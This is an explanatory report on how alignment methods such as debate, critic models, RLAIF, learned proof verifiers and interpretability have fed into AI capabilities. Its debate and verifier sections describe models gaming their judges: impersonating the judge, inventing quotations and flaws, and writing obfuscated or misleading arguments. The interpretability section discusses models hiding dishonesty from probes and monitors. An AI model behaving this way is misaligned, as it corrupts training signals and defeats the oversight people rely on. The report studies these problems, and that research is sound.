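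"AI Safety via Debate" (2018) tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits, because language models were then too weak to argue. A neural network trained to recognise a digit from six of its bright pixels, chosen at random, was right 59.4% of the time. Then two players who could see the whole picture took turns choosing which six pixels to show the network, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The true digit won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. In these games, the dishonest player had to name its false digit in advance. When it could change its digit during the game, the honest player won only 74.4% of the six-pixel games.

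The players were search programs that simulated thousands of possible continuations before each move, and they couldn't lie about a pixel. The experiment therefore shows that a weak judge can benefit when opponents choose the evidence, but it shows little about arguments in words. The programs used a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, a method from 2006, taken from DeepMind's work on the board game Go. The plan to train debaters against themselves also came from research on games. Irving and colleagues wanted developers to be able to reuse such advances, and hoped debaters would be about as strong as AI trained without safety measures.

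In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people for OpenAI, mostly on counterintuitive physics questions. The debates exposed a weakness that Barnes described as the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can quickly build a long argument that contains a mistake somewhere, and an equally able opponent can't find the mistake in reasonable time.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, propose that a debater should lose for relying on an argument that one small error could overturn. Suppose Alice says that most of 99 published papers support an assumption, and lists 66 that do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 are false examples. Her opponent, Bob, has about a one in four chance of catching her by checking one at random. If Alice had listed exactly 50 papers, a single false example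 could reverse the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under the new rules, Bob can object to such a fragile claim and win. The guarantee covers only questions that break down into claims that a small error can't overturn, and the number of debates needed rises quickly with the number of levels of argument. With a one in four chance at each of four levels, Bob finds the error in only one of every 256 debates on average.

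### Helping the judge

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) proposed recursive reward modelling at DeepMind a few months after debate was proposed. Developers first train an agent with ordinary human feedback on a task that people can judge. That agent then helps people judge the next agent, which does a harder task, and so on. For example, people training an AI novelist would otherwise have to read hundreds of novels. Assistants could summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how each character develops, and people can judge how well an assistant does each of these smaller tasks.

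The plan assumes that evaluating work is usually easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues admit that this fails for yes-or-no questions, but may hold if the answer must include an explanation. They didn't know whether a small mistake by one agent would lead to bigger mistakes by the next, and they ran no experiment on the recursion. They also required that there be no alignment tax in cost or performance.

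Leike later joined OpenAI, where his team tested one small step of the plan. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, fine-tuned language models to answer questions about a text and to point out flaws in such answers. People who were shown eight criticisms written by the model found about 50% more flaws than people who worked without them. In answers where someone had planted a flaw, people found it 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with help. The people who wrote the misleading answers considered 71% of the criticisms made with help valid, compared with 73% of those made without it, so the extra criticisms were not just noise.

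Larger models wrote more helpful criticisms, even though their own answers were harder to criticise. Saunders and colleagues believed that models had only recently become large enough to do this on realistic tasks, so the alignment method had again become practical only after a capability advance. The criticisms also helped large models, but not small ones, improve their own answers. This was a modest capability gain, because writing several new answers and picking the best worked about as well for a similar amount of computing.

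However, the models could often classify an answer as flawed without writing a criticism that showed a person the flaw, and this gap didn't clearly shrink as models grew. A judge who depends on a model's explanations may therefore miss problems that the model could detect.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI gave the judge no help. They fine-tuned a large model on labels produced by a small one, mistakes included, with the small model standing in for people and the large one for future AI. The large model generally outperformed the small one, presumably because its earlier training kept it from reproducing some of the mistakes. Burns and colleagues described this in their subtitle as "eliciting strong capabilities", which is close to how OpenAI had described InstructGPT.

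*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces the limits of imitating a weak teacher mainly to the teacher's quality and the training objective. The teacher has to be reasonably accurate and well calibrated, and developers have to stop training before the student also learns the teacher's mistakes.

### Models take over the judging

In December 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published Constitutional AI, which replaced some human judges with a model. A language model used a short list of written principles to criticise and rewrite its own answers to harmful requests, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the rewritten answers. A model then compared pairs of answers and chose the one that fitted the principles better. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices instead of human labels of harmlessness, and continued as in RLHF. People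 still wrote the principles and compared answers for helpfulness. The resulting assistant explained its objections to harmful requests instead of answering evasively.

This kind of training is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Anthropic used it to train models to be harmless, but a developer who changes the principles can use the same procedure to reward clearer essays or better business plans. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) think RLAIF could become the dominant way to train models on tasks without known answers.

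OpenAI's alignment researchers extended the work on critics to code. In 2024 Nat McAleese, Leike and others described CriticGPT, a model trained to find bugs in code written by other models. Ngo was referring to this research when he wrote that critics had found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data. Critics make mistakes too, and Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that critics sometimes invent problems. Even so, a model that finds bugs is clearly useful to a company that sells a coding assistant.

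The same year, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make solutions easier to check. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI pits AI models against each other*, they used a strong version of GPT-4 to write solutions to school maths problems and a much weaker version to check them. In some rounds the writer earned rewards for correct solutions that the checker accepted, and in others for wrong solutions that fooled it. The checker meanwhile learned to catch subtler errors, and training in this "prover-verifier game", as OpenAI called it, ended when the writer could no longer fool the checker. People made nearly twice as many mistakes checking solutions from a model trained only to be correct as they did checking solutions from the game. Here the alignment researchers wanted to make the reasoning readable while preserving accuracy.

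### A proof-writer and its critics

By 2025, reasoning models had become very good at competitions where a program can check the final answer, but an answer key can't grade a proof. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers often wrote invalid proofs and accepted invalid proofs when asked to check them. DeepSeek, the company behind R1, therefore trained a model to be a better judge of proofs.

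The researchers collected 17,503 problems, had a model write proofs and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A complete proof got 1, a mostly sound one 0.5 and a fatally flawed one 0. A second model, the verifier, learned to list a proof's problems and give it a score. Its reward was

1 − |s′ − s|

where s is the mathematician's score and s′ is the verifier's. If the mathematician gave a proof 0 and the verifier gave it 0.5, the reward was 0.5.

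The verifier could earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score, even if the problems it listed didn't exist. To prevent this, DeepSeek trained a third model, the meta-verifier, to judge the verifier's criticisms using mathematicians' assessments, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the criticisms, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier predicted the mathematicians' scores for proofs as accurately as before.

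DeepSeek then used the verifier as the reward model for a proof-writer. The writer also had to grade its own proof, because models tended to call their own work correct even when the verifier could easily find the flaws. Leaving out a check on the format, the writer's reward was

R = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (self-assessment score)

A model that writes a worthless proof receives a reward of 0.24 if it says the proof is worthless and correctly explains why, and nothing if it calls the proof perfect. For a proof with only minor errors, the total reward is 0.62 if the model assesses the proof accurately and at most 0.50 if it claims the proof is perfect. The reward therefore favors admitting mistakes. DeepSeek's aim was better proofs, because a model that notices its errors can fix them, but an alignment researcher might have chosen the same reward to make a model honest.

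As the proofs improved, people took longer to find the mistakes. DeepSeek had the verifier examine each new proof many times and used the meta-verifier to filter its objections. A proof got a low score if enough objections passed the filter, and a score of 1 if none did. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels completely replaced human ones.

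The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. To do this, it kept a pool of candidate proofs for each problem, checked each proof 64 times and rewrote the best ones for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the results. On problems it didn't fully solve, the model could usually identify what was wrong with its proof.

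Li and colleagues call this training "debate-like" because one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. It is at least as close to recursive reward modelling, in which one trained assistant helps to evaluate the next. But the researchers started each proof-writer from the latest verifier, and the final model did both jobs, so DeepSeek's judge was not weaker than the model it supervised. DeepSeekMath-V2 is therefore good evidence that learned judges can train a stronger model, but weaker evidence that people could use them to supervise a system far beyond their own ability.

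### The "universal verifier" reports

In the summer of 2025, press reports described a "universal verifier" at OpenAI, a language model that grades another model's answers, partly by researching them. The verifier was supposed to extend reinforcement learning to subjects without answer keys. Some reports traced it to the company's Superalignment team, which OpenAI had set up in 2023 to work on controlling superhuman AI and disbanded in 2024. If those reports are right, the verifier is the most direct case since RLHF of alignment research contributing to a leading company's capabilities.

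The best first-hand source on the related research is Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an interview with the three people who led OpenAI's work on the 2025 IMO, where an experimental model reached a gold-medal score. Alex Wei says early progress on hard-to-verify tasks made the team excited about the technique. Noam Brown says that Wei had been working on it for some time, that some colleagues were sceptical, and that OpenAI had used or planned to use the team's methods in other systems. The proofs were in ordinary language, and the team had former IMO medallists grade them. Brown was reluctant to discuss the exact techniques.

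The interview confirms that OpenAI had found a way to use reinforcement learning on work that is hard to check, but it doesn't connect this to the Superalignment team. Brown and Wei both came from research on games, including poker and Diplomacy. The connection is plausible, since OpenAI's alignment researchers had just published CriticGPT and the prover-verifier game, but it still rests on press reports.

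### Debate as a reward signal

Debate itself took much longer to become a training method. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't significantly help people answer questions about a text they hadn't fully read. Julian Michael and colleagues had more success in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), where judges could question the debaters between turns and the debaters could quote the text. Their method worked with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4. In much of this research, debate may have helped mainly by showing judges passages they would otherwise have missed.

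Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate helps when the judge can see everything. A strong model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, another copy of it agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the strong model argued for its own solution with no critic. The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving every solution.

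| Strong model and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic (percentage points) | Correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
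| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the two critic-judge pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's argument without testing it. Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong solutions, which matters in training because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the model to repeat it. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single criticism would be enough.

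Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the first gain in the table fell to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions. They also didn't train any model on the judges' verdicts, and a critic that helps on existing answers may not help once both sides are being trained to win.

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family on maths problems, using a weaker model, Flash Lite, as the judge. In ordinary RLAIF, the model, which they call Alice, wrote a solution and the judge voted on it eight times. Alice's reward was its share of the votes, so six votes earned 0.75. In debate, a second copy called Bob criticised the solution before the judge voted, and received the rest of the reward, here 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only for measurement.

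Without Bob, Alice learned to exploit the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included text that impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge's reviews shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Rewards kept rising while accuracy fell. Stiennon and colleagues had seen the same over-optimisation in summaries six years earlier.

With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed closely related to the truth for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak. That peak was 74.7%, slightly higher than the 72.6% for ordinary RLAIF. Training with the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between ordinary RLAIF and training with the key. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. Without an answer key, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they can't choose to stop training at the peak.

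Limiting the judge's reasoning made it easier to fool, but letting Alice reply to Bob made up for some of this. Elasky and colleagues had found no value in replies, but they weren't training the debaters.

The debaters' behaviour was less reassuring. Bob was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but the reward trained it to attack them all, often over trivial ambiguities. With the weakened judge, Bob made up quotations and Alice resorted to capital letters and accusations. In early trials without a word limit, Bob won almost every debate by writing at length, so the researchers limited its criticisms to 150 words. They think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. In another 2026 experiment, by Wells and colleagues, debate training also raised accuracy while the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

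Debate training was also slower and more expensive than RLAIF, and the researchers tested it only on maths problems with definite answers. In subjects where opinions differ, a persuasive but wrong argument may be much harder to recognise. So far, debate looks like a promising way to keep a weak judge useful for longer, but it hasn't produced the honest debaters that Irving and colleagues hoped for.

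### Would capability researchers have got there anyway?

Alignment researchers published most of these methods before anyone used them to make models more capable, but that doesn't show that the later uses depended on their work.

DeepSeekMath-V2 is the best evidence that capability researchers developed these methods independently of the alignment proposals. Shao and colleagues began with a capabilities problem: how to grade proofs, which can't be checked against an answer key. They cite earlier work on proof-checking software and on reasoning models that evaluate proofs or refine their own solutions, but none of the alignment papers on debate, recursive reward modelling or self-critique. They seem to have added a critic because they needed a reward, and a second critic to check the first because the first could exploit its reward. Missing citations are weak evidence, since researchers also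 pick up ideas from conversation and blog posts, and RLHF had already made it normal to train a model against a learned judge. But each of DeepSeek's steps was a natural response to the problem before it, so another group with the same goal could well have taken them.

Other researchers were also moving toward using language models as judges. *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers* describes a language-model judge as the usual workaround in fields such as chemistry and law, where simple rules can't check an answer. Elasky and colleagues report that by 2023 strong language models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, and that human labels were expensive. Someone would surely have tried replacing human labelers with models to save money.

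Constitutional AI probably affected the timing of model-based judging. Both of the 2026 debate papers credit it for RLAIF, and it gave developers a working method just as models were becoming good enough to act as judges. Without it, model-based judging would most likely have arrived later, perhaps by a year or two. That is a guess, but a long delay seems unlikely because the need and the tools were both obvious.

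The case for alignment research is stronger when the judge is weaker than the model. Capability researchers can usually pick the best judge available, as DeepSeek did, so they have had less reason to study what happens with a worse one. Kenton and colleagues chose a weak judge because they expect companies to use each generation of models to train the next. Companies that do so may find debate useful in ordinary training, and the capability gain would then come from research on a problem that mostly alignment researchers had studied.

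## Interpretability from reading models to shaping them, 2020 to 2026

RLHF and scalable oversight produce rewards that developers can use directly to train a stronger model, whereas interpretability produces descriptions of what a model is doing. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI published studies of image-recognition networks, tracing how a few units combine to detect a curve or a dog's head. They wanted to understand the networks rather than improve their performance. Several of them later moved to Anthropic and turned to language models, hoping to find what inside a model causes dangerous behaviour.

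Interpretability research can contribute to capability advances, even though describing a model doesn't itself make the model more capable. The best-known example starts with a small mechanism called an induction head.

### Induction heads

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, parts called attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Suppose a model reads "Ada Finch locked the shop. An hour later, Ada", with each word as one token.

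Two heads in different layers work together to predict "Finch". The head in the earlier layer copies information about the previous token into each position, so the position of "Finch" records that "Ada" came before it. When the model reaches the second "Ada", the head in the later layer, called the induction head, finds the position that follows the first "Ada" and makes "Finch" more likely to be predicted next. The rule is [A][B] … [A] → [B] for any A and B, so it also works for names that never appeared in the training data.

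Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, asked how far this mechanism explains in-context learning, which is a model's improvement at prediction as it reads more of a text. They measured it by comparing a model's errors on the 500th and 50th tokens. They followed 34 transformers through training, and in every model with more than one layer, in-context learning improved sharply just as induction heads formed. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed too. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of their in-context learning.

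They suggested that induction heads, in a looser form that matches similar tokens as well as identical ones, might account for most in-context learning in large models. They rated their evidence as only medium because it was correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper, adds a causal test on made-up token sequences. With their induction heads disabled, models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did better than chance but much worse than before. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference. The heads are clearly needed for this kind of prediction, though they may matter less for ordinary text.

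The research on induction heads suggested a test for models without attention. It didn't show how to build a better transformer, since transformers learn induction heads without help.

### A design made to pass the test

Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so a text twice as long takes about four times the work. State space models avoid this by keeping a running summary of fixed size. For each new token they compute

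x_i = A x_(i−1) + B u_i

where u_i is the new input, x_i is the updated summary, A controls what the model keeps and B controls what it adds. In 2022 these models were cheap on long texts but worse than transformers at language.

Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, looked for the reason with two small tests. In the induction-head test, a model has to recall which token followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. In associative recall, it has to remember several pairs, so after "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" the right answer is 2. They cited Olsson and colleagues for the argument that such skills explain most in-context learning. Existing state space models did poorly on the tests, so they designed a new layer, H3, to pass them:

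output = Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

Q, K and V are three versions of the input, and ⊙ means multiplying number by number. SSM_shift is a state space model that stores the last few tokens, and SSM_diag is one that can store information for the rest of the text. In the example, when the model reads "2", SSM_shift still holds "a", and multiplying by V stores the 2 in SSM_diag. When "a" appears again, multiplying by Q retrieves the 2. SSM_shift does much the same job as the attention head that records the previous token.

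The table gives accuracy on the two tests, and perplexity on ordinary web text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

| Model | Induction-head test | Associative recall | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% | – | – |
| S4D (state space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | – |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
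| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100.0% | 100.0% | 20.6 | – |

H3 alone came close to the transformer, and with two attention layers it did better than the transformer. But Gated State Spaces was almost as good as H3 once it also had two attention layers, even though it had failed the induction-head test without them. Presumably the attention layers can handle recall for the whole model. The design that came from interpretability therefore helped much more in a model without attention than in a hybrid.

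The researchers might also have found the weakness without Olsson and colleagues' work, because associative recall was already an established test. Part of H3's practical appeal came from hardware engineering, in the form of FlashConv, a faster way of running state space models on graphics chips.

### What became of H3 and Hyena

Two months later, several of the same researchers generalised H3 in *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023). Their design alternates the same kind of multiplication with long convolutions, which are weighted sums over the earlier tokens. H3 is the special case with two rounds. The researchers credited mechanistic interpretability for their recall and induction tests, which they made harder with more kinds of token and much longer sequences. A Hyena model with 335 million parameters matched a transformer's perplexity with 20% less computation. The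 Hyena layer was twice as fast as well-optimised attention on texts of about 8,000 tokens and 100 times as fast at 64,000.

Mamba soon replaced both designs. H3 and Hyena apply the same fixed filters to every text. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) let the current token influence what the model keeps in its summary, so it can skip filler and hold on to a name. Dao had also worked on H3 and Hyena. Gu and Dao used the induction-head test as one of two motivating examples, and they built Mamba's basic block by merging H3's design with another standard component. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling*, a 2025 survey, calls H3 the most successful attempt to make a model respond to content while keeping its filters fixed.

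No company is known to have built a frontier model on H3 or Hyena itself, but Mamba has been used in a large model. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes an open model with 550 billion parameters that combines Mamba layers with attention. This is the clearest link from research on induction heads to a large modern model.

The connection to Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is weaker. According to Kimi's announcement (2026), K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and still trailed the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* dates the release of an updated version, K3.1 Pro, to November.

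K3 uses a layer called Kimi Delta Attention. Chen, Choudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos*, trace the layer to an earlier design called DeltaNet and describe its short convolution over neighbouring tokens. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) presents this convolution in DeltaNet as a generalisation of H3's shift model. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, kept the convolution in the next version of DeltaNet, from which Kimi's layer descends.

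Even so, K3 may not have needed H3. Gu and Dao describe H3's shift model as a standard local convolution under another name, and DeltaNet passed a demanding recall test without any convolution. DeltaNet's main idea, the delta rule, dates from 1960. Suppose a text gives a door code as 4417 and later changes it to 9020. A simpler model adds the new code to the old one in memory, which blurs the two, while the delta rule removes the old code as it writes the new one.

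According to *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026), frontier models that use these more efficient layers also keep some attention, either over the whole text or over a sliding window of recent tokens. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that this is because attention helps models find information in a text. On six tests of finding information in real documents, their model without attention averaged 30.6%, a transformer 37.0%, and their two hybrids 39.0% and 40.1%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish enough about their models' architectures for outsiders to tell whether those models use any of this work.

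### The argument over publishing

H3 gave alignment researchers a concrete case to argue over, and in 2023 they debated whether to publish interpretability findings at all.

Those who urged caution pointed out that people can more easily improve a machine they understand. An interpretability finding might lead directly to a better design, or it might motivate somebody else's design, as happened with H3. Tools that show whether a model has learned something could also speed up ordinary development. As interpretability improved, it would become more useful to both alignment and capabilities research. Capabilities researchers would probably benefit more from any general finding, because there are more of them and progress in their field is easier. The advocates of caution also noted that nobody can withdraw a finding once it is on the internet.

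Others replied that few capability advances had come from a detailed understanding of networks, and that most had come from broad insights and trial and error. Many methods that make a network easier to interpret also make it perform worse. They also argued that interpretability was immature and needed many more people, including academics, and that secrecy would keep them away.

A good reply to the argument from numbers was that capabilities researchers may find progress easier because they have many ways to make it. If so, one more would help them little, but it could help alignment researchers a great deal if they have hardly any. H3 fits this reply fairly well, because people who wanted attention to use less compute had other options, including the delta rule. But the reply only works for findings that do help alignment, and in 2023 the cautious side could point to more papers that used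 interpretability for capabilities than for alignment.

Some proposed deciding case by case whether to publish, and first showing the riskiest work to a few trusted people. Another suggestion was to study models' values instead of transformers in general, so that any use of the results would probably be for alignment. But such targeted research is less likely to turn up problems nobody has thought of.

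Even the person who warned about H3 doubted that this type of architecture would become the state of the art. That forecast has held up only moderately well, since hybrids with related layers are now among the largest open models. The leading companies' best models may or may not use such layers.

### Other practical gains

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) lists more cases in which interpretability improved models. The original papers support three of these cases, including H3.

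In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus developed a way to display the patterns that activated each unit in a leading image classifier. The pictures revealed flaws in the first two layers. Zeiler and Fergus corrected the flaws by shrinking the first layer's filters from 11 pixels across to 7 and moving them across the image in smaller steps, and the classifier made fewer errors.

Ten years later, Timothée Darcet and colleagues found that large vision transformers were using plain background patches to store information about the whole image. When they gave the models a few extra tokens for this purpose, the models stopped using the background patches this way and got better at tasks such as locating objects.

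Neither project was safety research. They support the claim that understanding a network helps people improve it, but they aren't evidence of how often safety researchers improve networks by accident. Potts also counts informal analysis as interpretability, such as work on how transformers represent word order. Under a definition that broad, almost any careful study of a network qualifies, so interpretability's contribution to capability is bound to look large.

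Potts is much less impressed by the results for safety. His example is from 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions, without finding what inside the model had caused it. He was optimistic about the long run, but in August 2025 he still had no safety success to point to.

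### Steering a model through its activations

Interpretability had by then given alignment researchers at least one new method. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Many concepts correspond roughly to directions in the space of these numbers, so researchers can strengthen a concept by adding its direction while the model runs:

h′ = h + c × v

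Here h is the model's activation, v is the direction and c is the strength. In 2023 Alex Turner and colleagues obtained v by running GPT-2 on the words "Love" and "Hate" separately and subtracting one set of activations from the other. When they added this vector, without retraining the model, it continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love.

The same year, Kenneth Li and colleagues found directions in a small chatbot's activations that were associated with true statements. Shifting the activations along these directions raised the share of truthful answers on a standard test from 32.5% to 65.1%. This counts as alignment in the ordinary sense because the model already had the knowledge. It also helps anyone who wants correct answers, much like OpenAI's work to bring out abilities GPT-3 already had.

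In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues, including Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, automated the search for persona vectors, their name for directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. For a trait such as sycophancy, a language model writes some instructions that encourage it and some that discourage it. The researchers run the model they are studying under both sets of instructions and take the difference between the average activations. They can use the resulting vector to detect a trait becoming stronger during a conversation or during training, and to help identify the training examples responsible.

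They also used the vectors to prevent harmful changes. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on data that would make it sycophantic. If the researchers add the sycophancy vector to the activations throughout training, the model is already sycophantic, so training changes its weights less in that direction. When they then remove the vector, the model is less sycophantic than it would otherwise have been. This did little damage to general ability, though it did not obviously improve it either. Subtracting the vector from a finished model, by contrast, could make it perform worse.

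### Intentional design

In February 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire proposed making such interventions a regular part of training, an approach that its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* calls intentional design. Developers usually train a model, test it, change the data and try again. Goodfire instead wants to see what a model is about to learn from each example and decide which parts to keep.

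Its illustration is a text that solves a maths problem in the voice of a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at maths and also starts talking like a pirate. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, each of which another model can label in words. For every feature it computes

score = average over tokens of [a × (d · g)]

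where a is how active the feature is, d is its direction, and g is the gradient, which represents the change that training would make. The scores indicate how strongly the text would affect each feature. A person, or a language model following written principles, could then keep the maths and leave out the pirate. Simply deleting the pirate direction from the gradient fails, because the model finds another way to learn the accent. Goodfire says it has algorithms that avoid this.

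Goodfire expects the same method to let developers align the training process. It also expects models to learn from far fewer examples, because an expert's comment in plain language contains much more information than a single score. Used this way, interpretability would be as closely tied to capability as RLHF is.

A common objection to training against a measuring tool is that it makes the tool unreliable. Suppose developers penalise a model whenever a probe, a small program that reads the model's activations, detects dishonesty. The model may become more honest, or it may represent dishonesty in a way that the probe misses. The developers would see the same reassuring reading in both cases. Researchers have the same worry about penalising models for bad intentions that appear in their written reasoning.

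Goodfire agrees that this happens when developers train against a probe naively. In its work on hallucinations (made-up facts), the model in training writes an answer, a frozen copy of the model processes that answer, and the probe is run on the copy's activations. The probe isn't applied to the activations of the model in training, so that model can change its reward only by writing something different. Goodfire reports that hallucinations fell, that the method kept working through billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model itself.

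This improves on the naive method, but a model could still learn to write text that misleads the frozen copy, much as models learn to exploit a reward model. Made-up facts are also a fairly easy case because people can often check them, but nobody can check in the same way whether a model is hiding its intentions.

Goodfire's other answer is to use different tools for training and testing. Training tools have to take little compute because developers run them constantly, while a final test can be slow and thorough. Goodfire might train with sparse autoencoders and test with models that answer questions about another model's activations. It concedes that all such solutions are still hypothetical and that tools relying on the same assumptions could miss the same problems.

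Critics of the proposal doubt that selecting what a model learns avoids the problem. The selection is reliable only if developers can interpret every relevant part of an update, because unwanted lessons may otherwise end up in the parts they don't understand. Goodfire calls its own method of reading gradients "somewhat hacky", so this objection has some force for now.

### New priorities at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

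Goodfire still wants to push interpretability as far as it can go, but two of the field's largest teams have become less ambitious about explaining models completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team said it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. It now starts with a problem that matters for safety, chooses a task on which it can measure progress, and tries simple methods before complicated ones. If asking the model or reading its written reasoning works as well as analysing its activations, the team uses the easier method.

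Anthropic made a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that the team would concentrate on safety work that could pay off within 18 months, because a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. The team was having more success translating a model's internal activity into text. Some of the monitors Anthropic runs in production are now based on such tools, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Their use in production is a partial example of the safety success that Potts found missing in 2025.

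These changes bring both teams closer to the targeted research that some people recommended in 2023. A monitor for deception is less likely than a general theory of how transformers learn to inspire a new architecture. But a tool that explains a model's behaviour in plain words would also help engineers find out why a coding assistant keeps failing, so practical interpretability won't necessarily have fewer commercial uses.

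### Is interpretability the least coupled?

So far, interpretability seems less closely tied to capability than RLHF or scalable oversight. RLHF helped turn language models into products, and researchers have used learned judges to train models to write better proofs. The best-documented contribution of safety-motivated interpretability to capability is a test that helped researchers design alternatives to attention that need less compute, and they might well have designed them without it.

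One reason is that an interpretability finding can't improve a model until someone turns it into a design. Fu and colleagues had to invent a new layer and train it, whereas a company with a better reward model can use it in its next training run. Companies have also been able to make progress more easily by training larger models on more data, which didn't require much understanding of the resulting models.

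Interpretability has done little for capabilities partly because researchers still understand very little of what happens inside a large model. For the same reason, it has done little for safety or anything else. If this explanation is right, interpretability should contribute more to capabilities as its tools improve, and its small effect on them so far is weak evidence about the future.

Whether interpretability advances capabilities also depends on how the tools are used. Anthropic can run a monitor on a finished model without making the model more capable, and can keep the monitor out of training. Goodfire wants to use similar knowledge to guide every training update. If its method works and saves as much data as the company hopes, developers will have a strong commercial reason to adopt it, whether or not they care about alignment.

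## Measuring how far alignment and capability move together

RLHF, scalable oversight and interpretability have each contributed to capability, but the best-known examples may not be typical. Researchers can measure the connection more directly by training a model for alignment and testing whether its other abilities change. They can also compare many finished models to see whether the more capable ones get better safety scores. Or they can count how many people work on both problems and look at whose papers those people cite.

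### What InstructGPT lost

The training experiment is the cleanest of these because researchers can compare a model with its own earlier version. OpenAI made that comparison for InstructGPT and found notable losses on four public tests. SQuAD and DROP consist of questions about a passage of text, HellaSwag requires choosing the ending that best fits a short description, and the fourth test is translating French sentences into English.

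OpenAI's fix, mixing in pre-training data, changed what the training aimed for:

objective = penalised reward on customers' prompts + γ × log-probability of pre-training text

The first term is the usual RLHF objective. The second keeps the model good at predicting ordinary text, which helps preserve skills that customers' prompts rarely use, and γ sets its weight. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the change greatly reduced the performance losses, and raters liked the answers as much as before.

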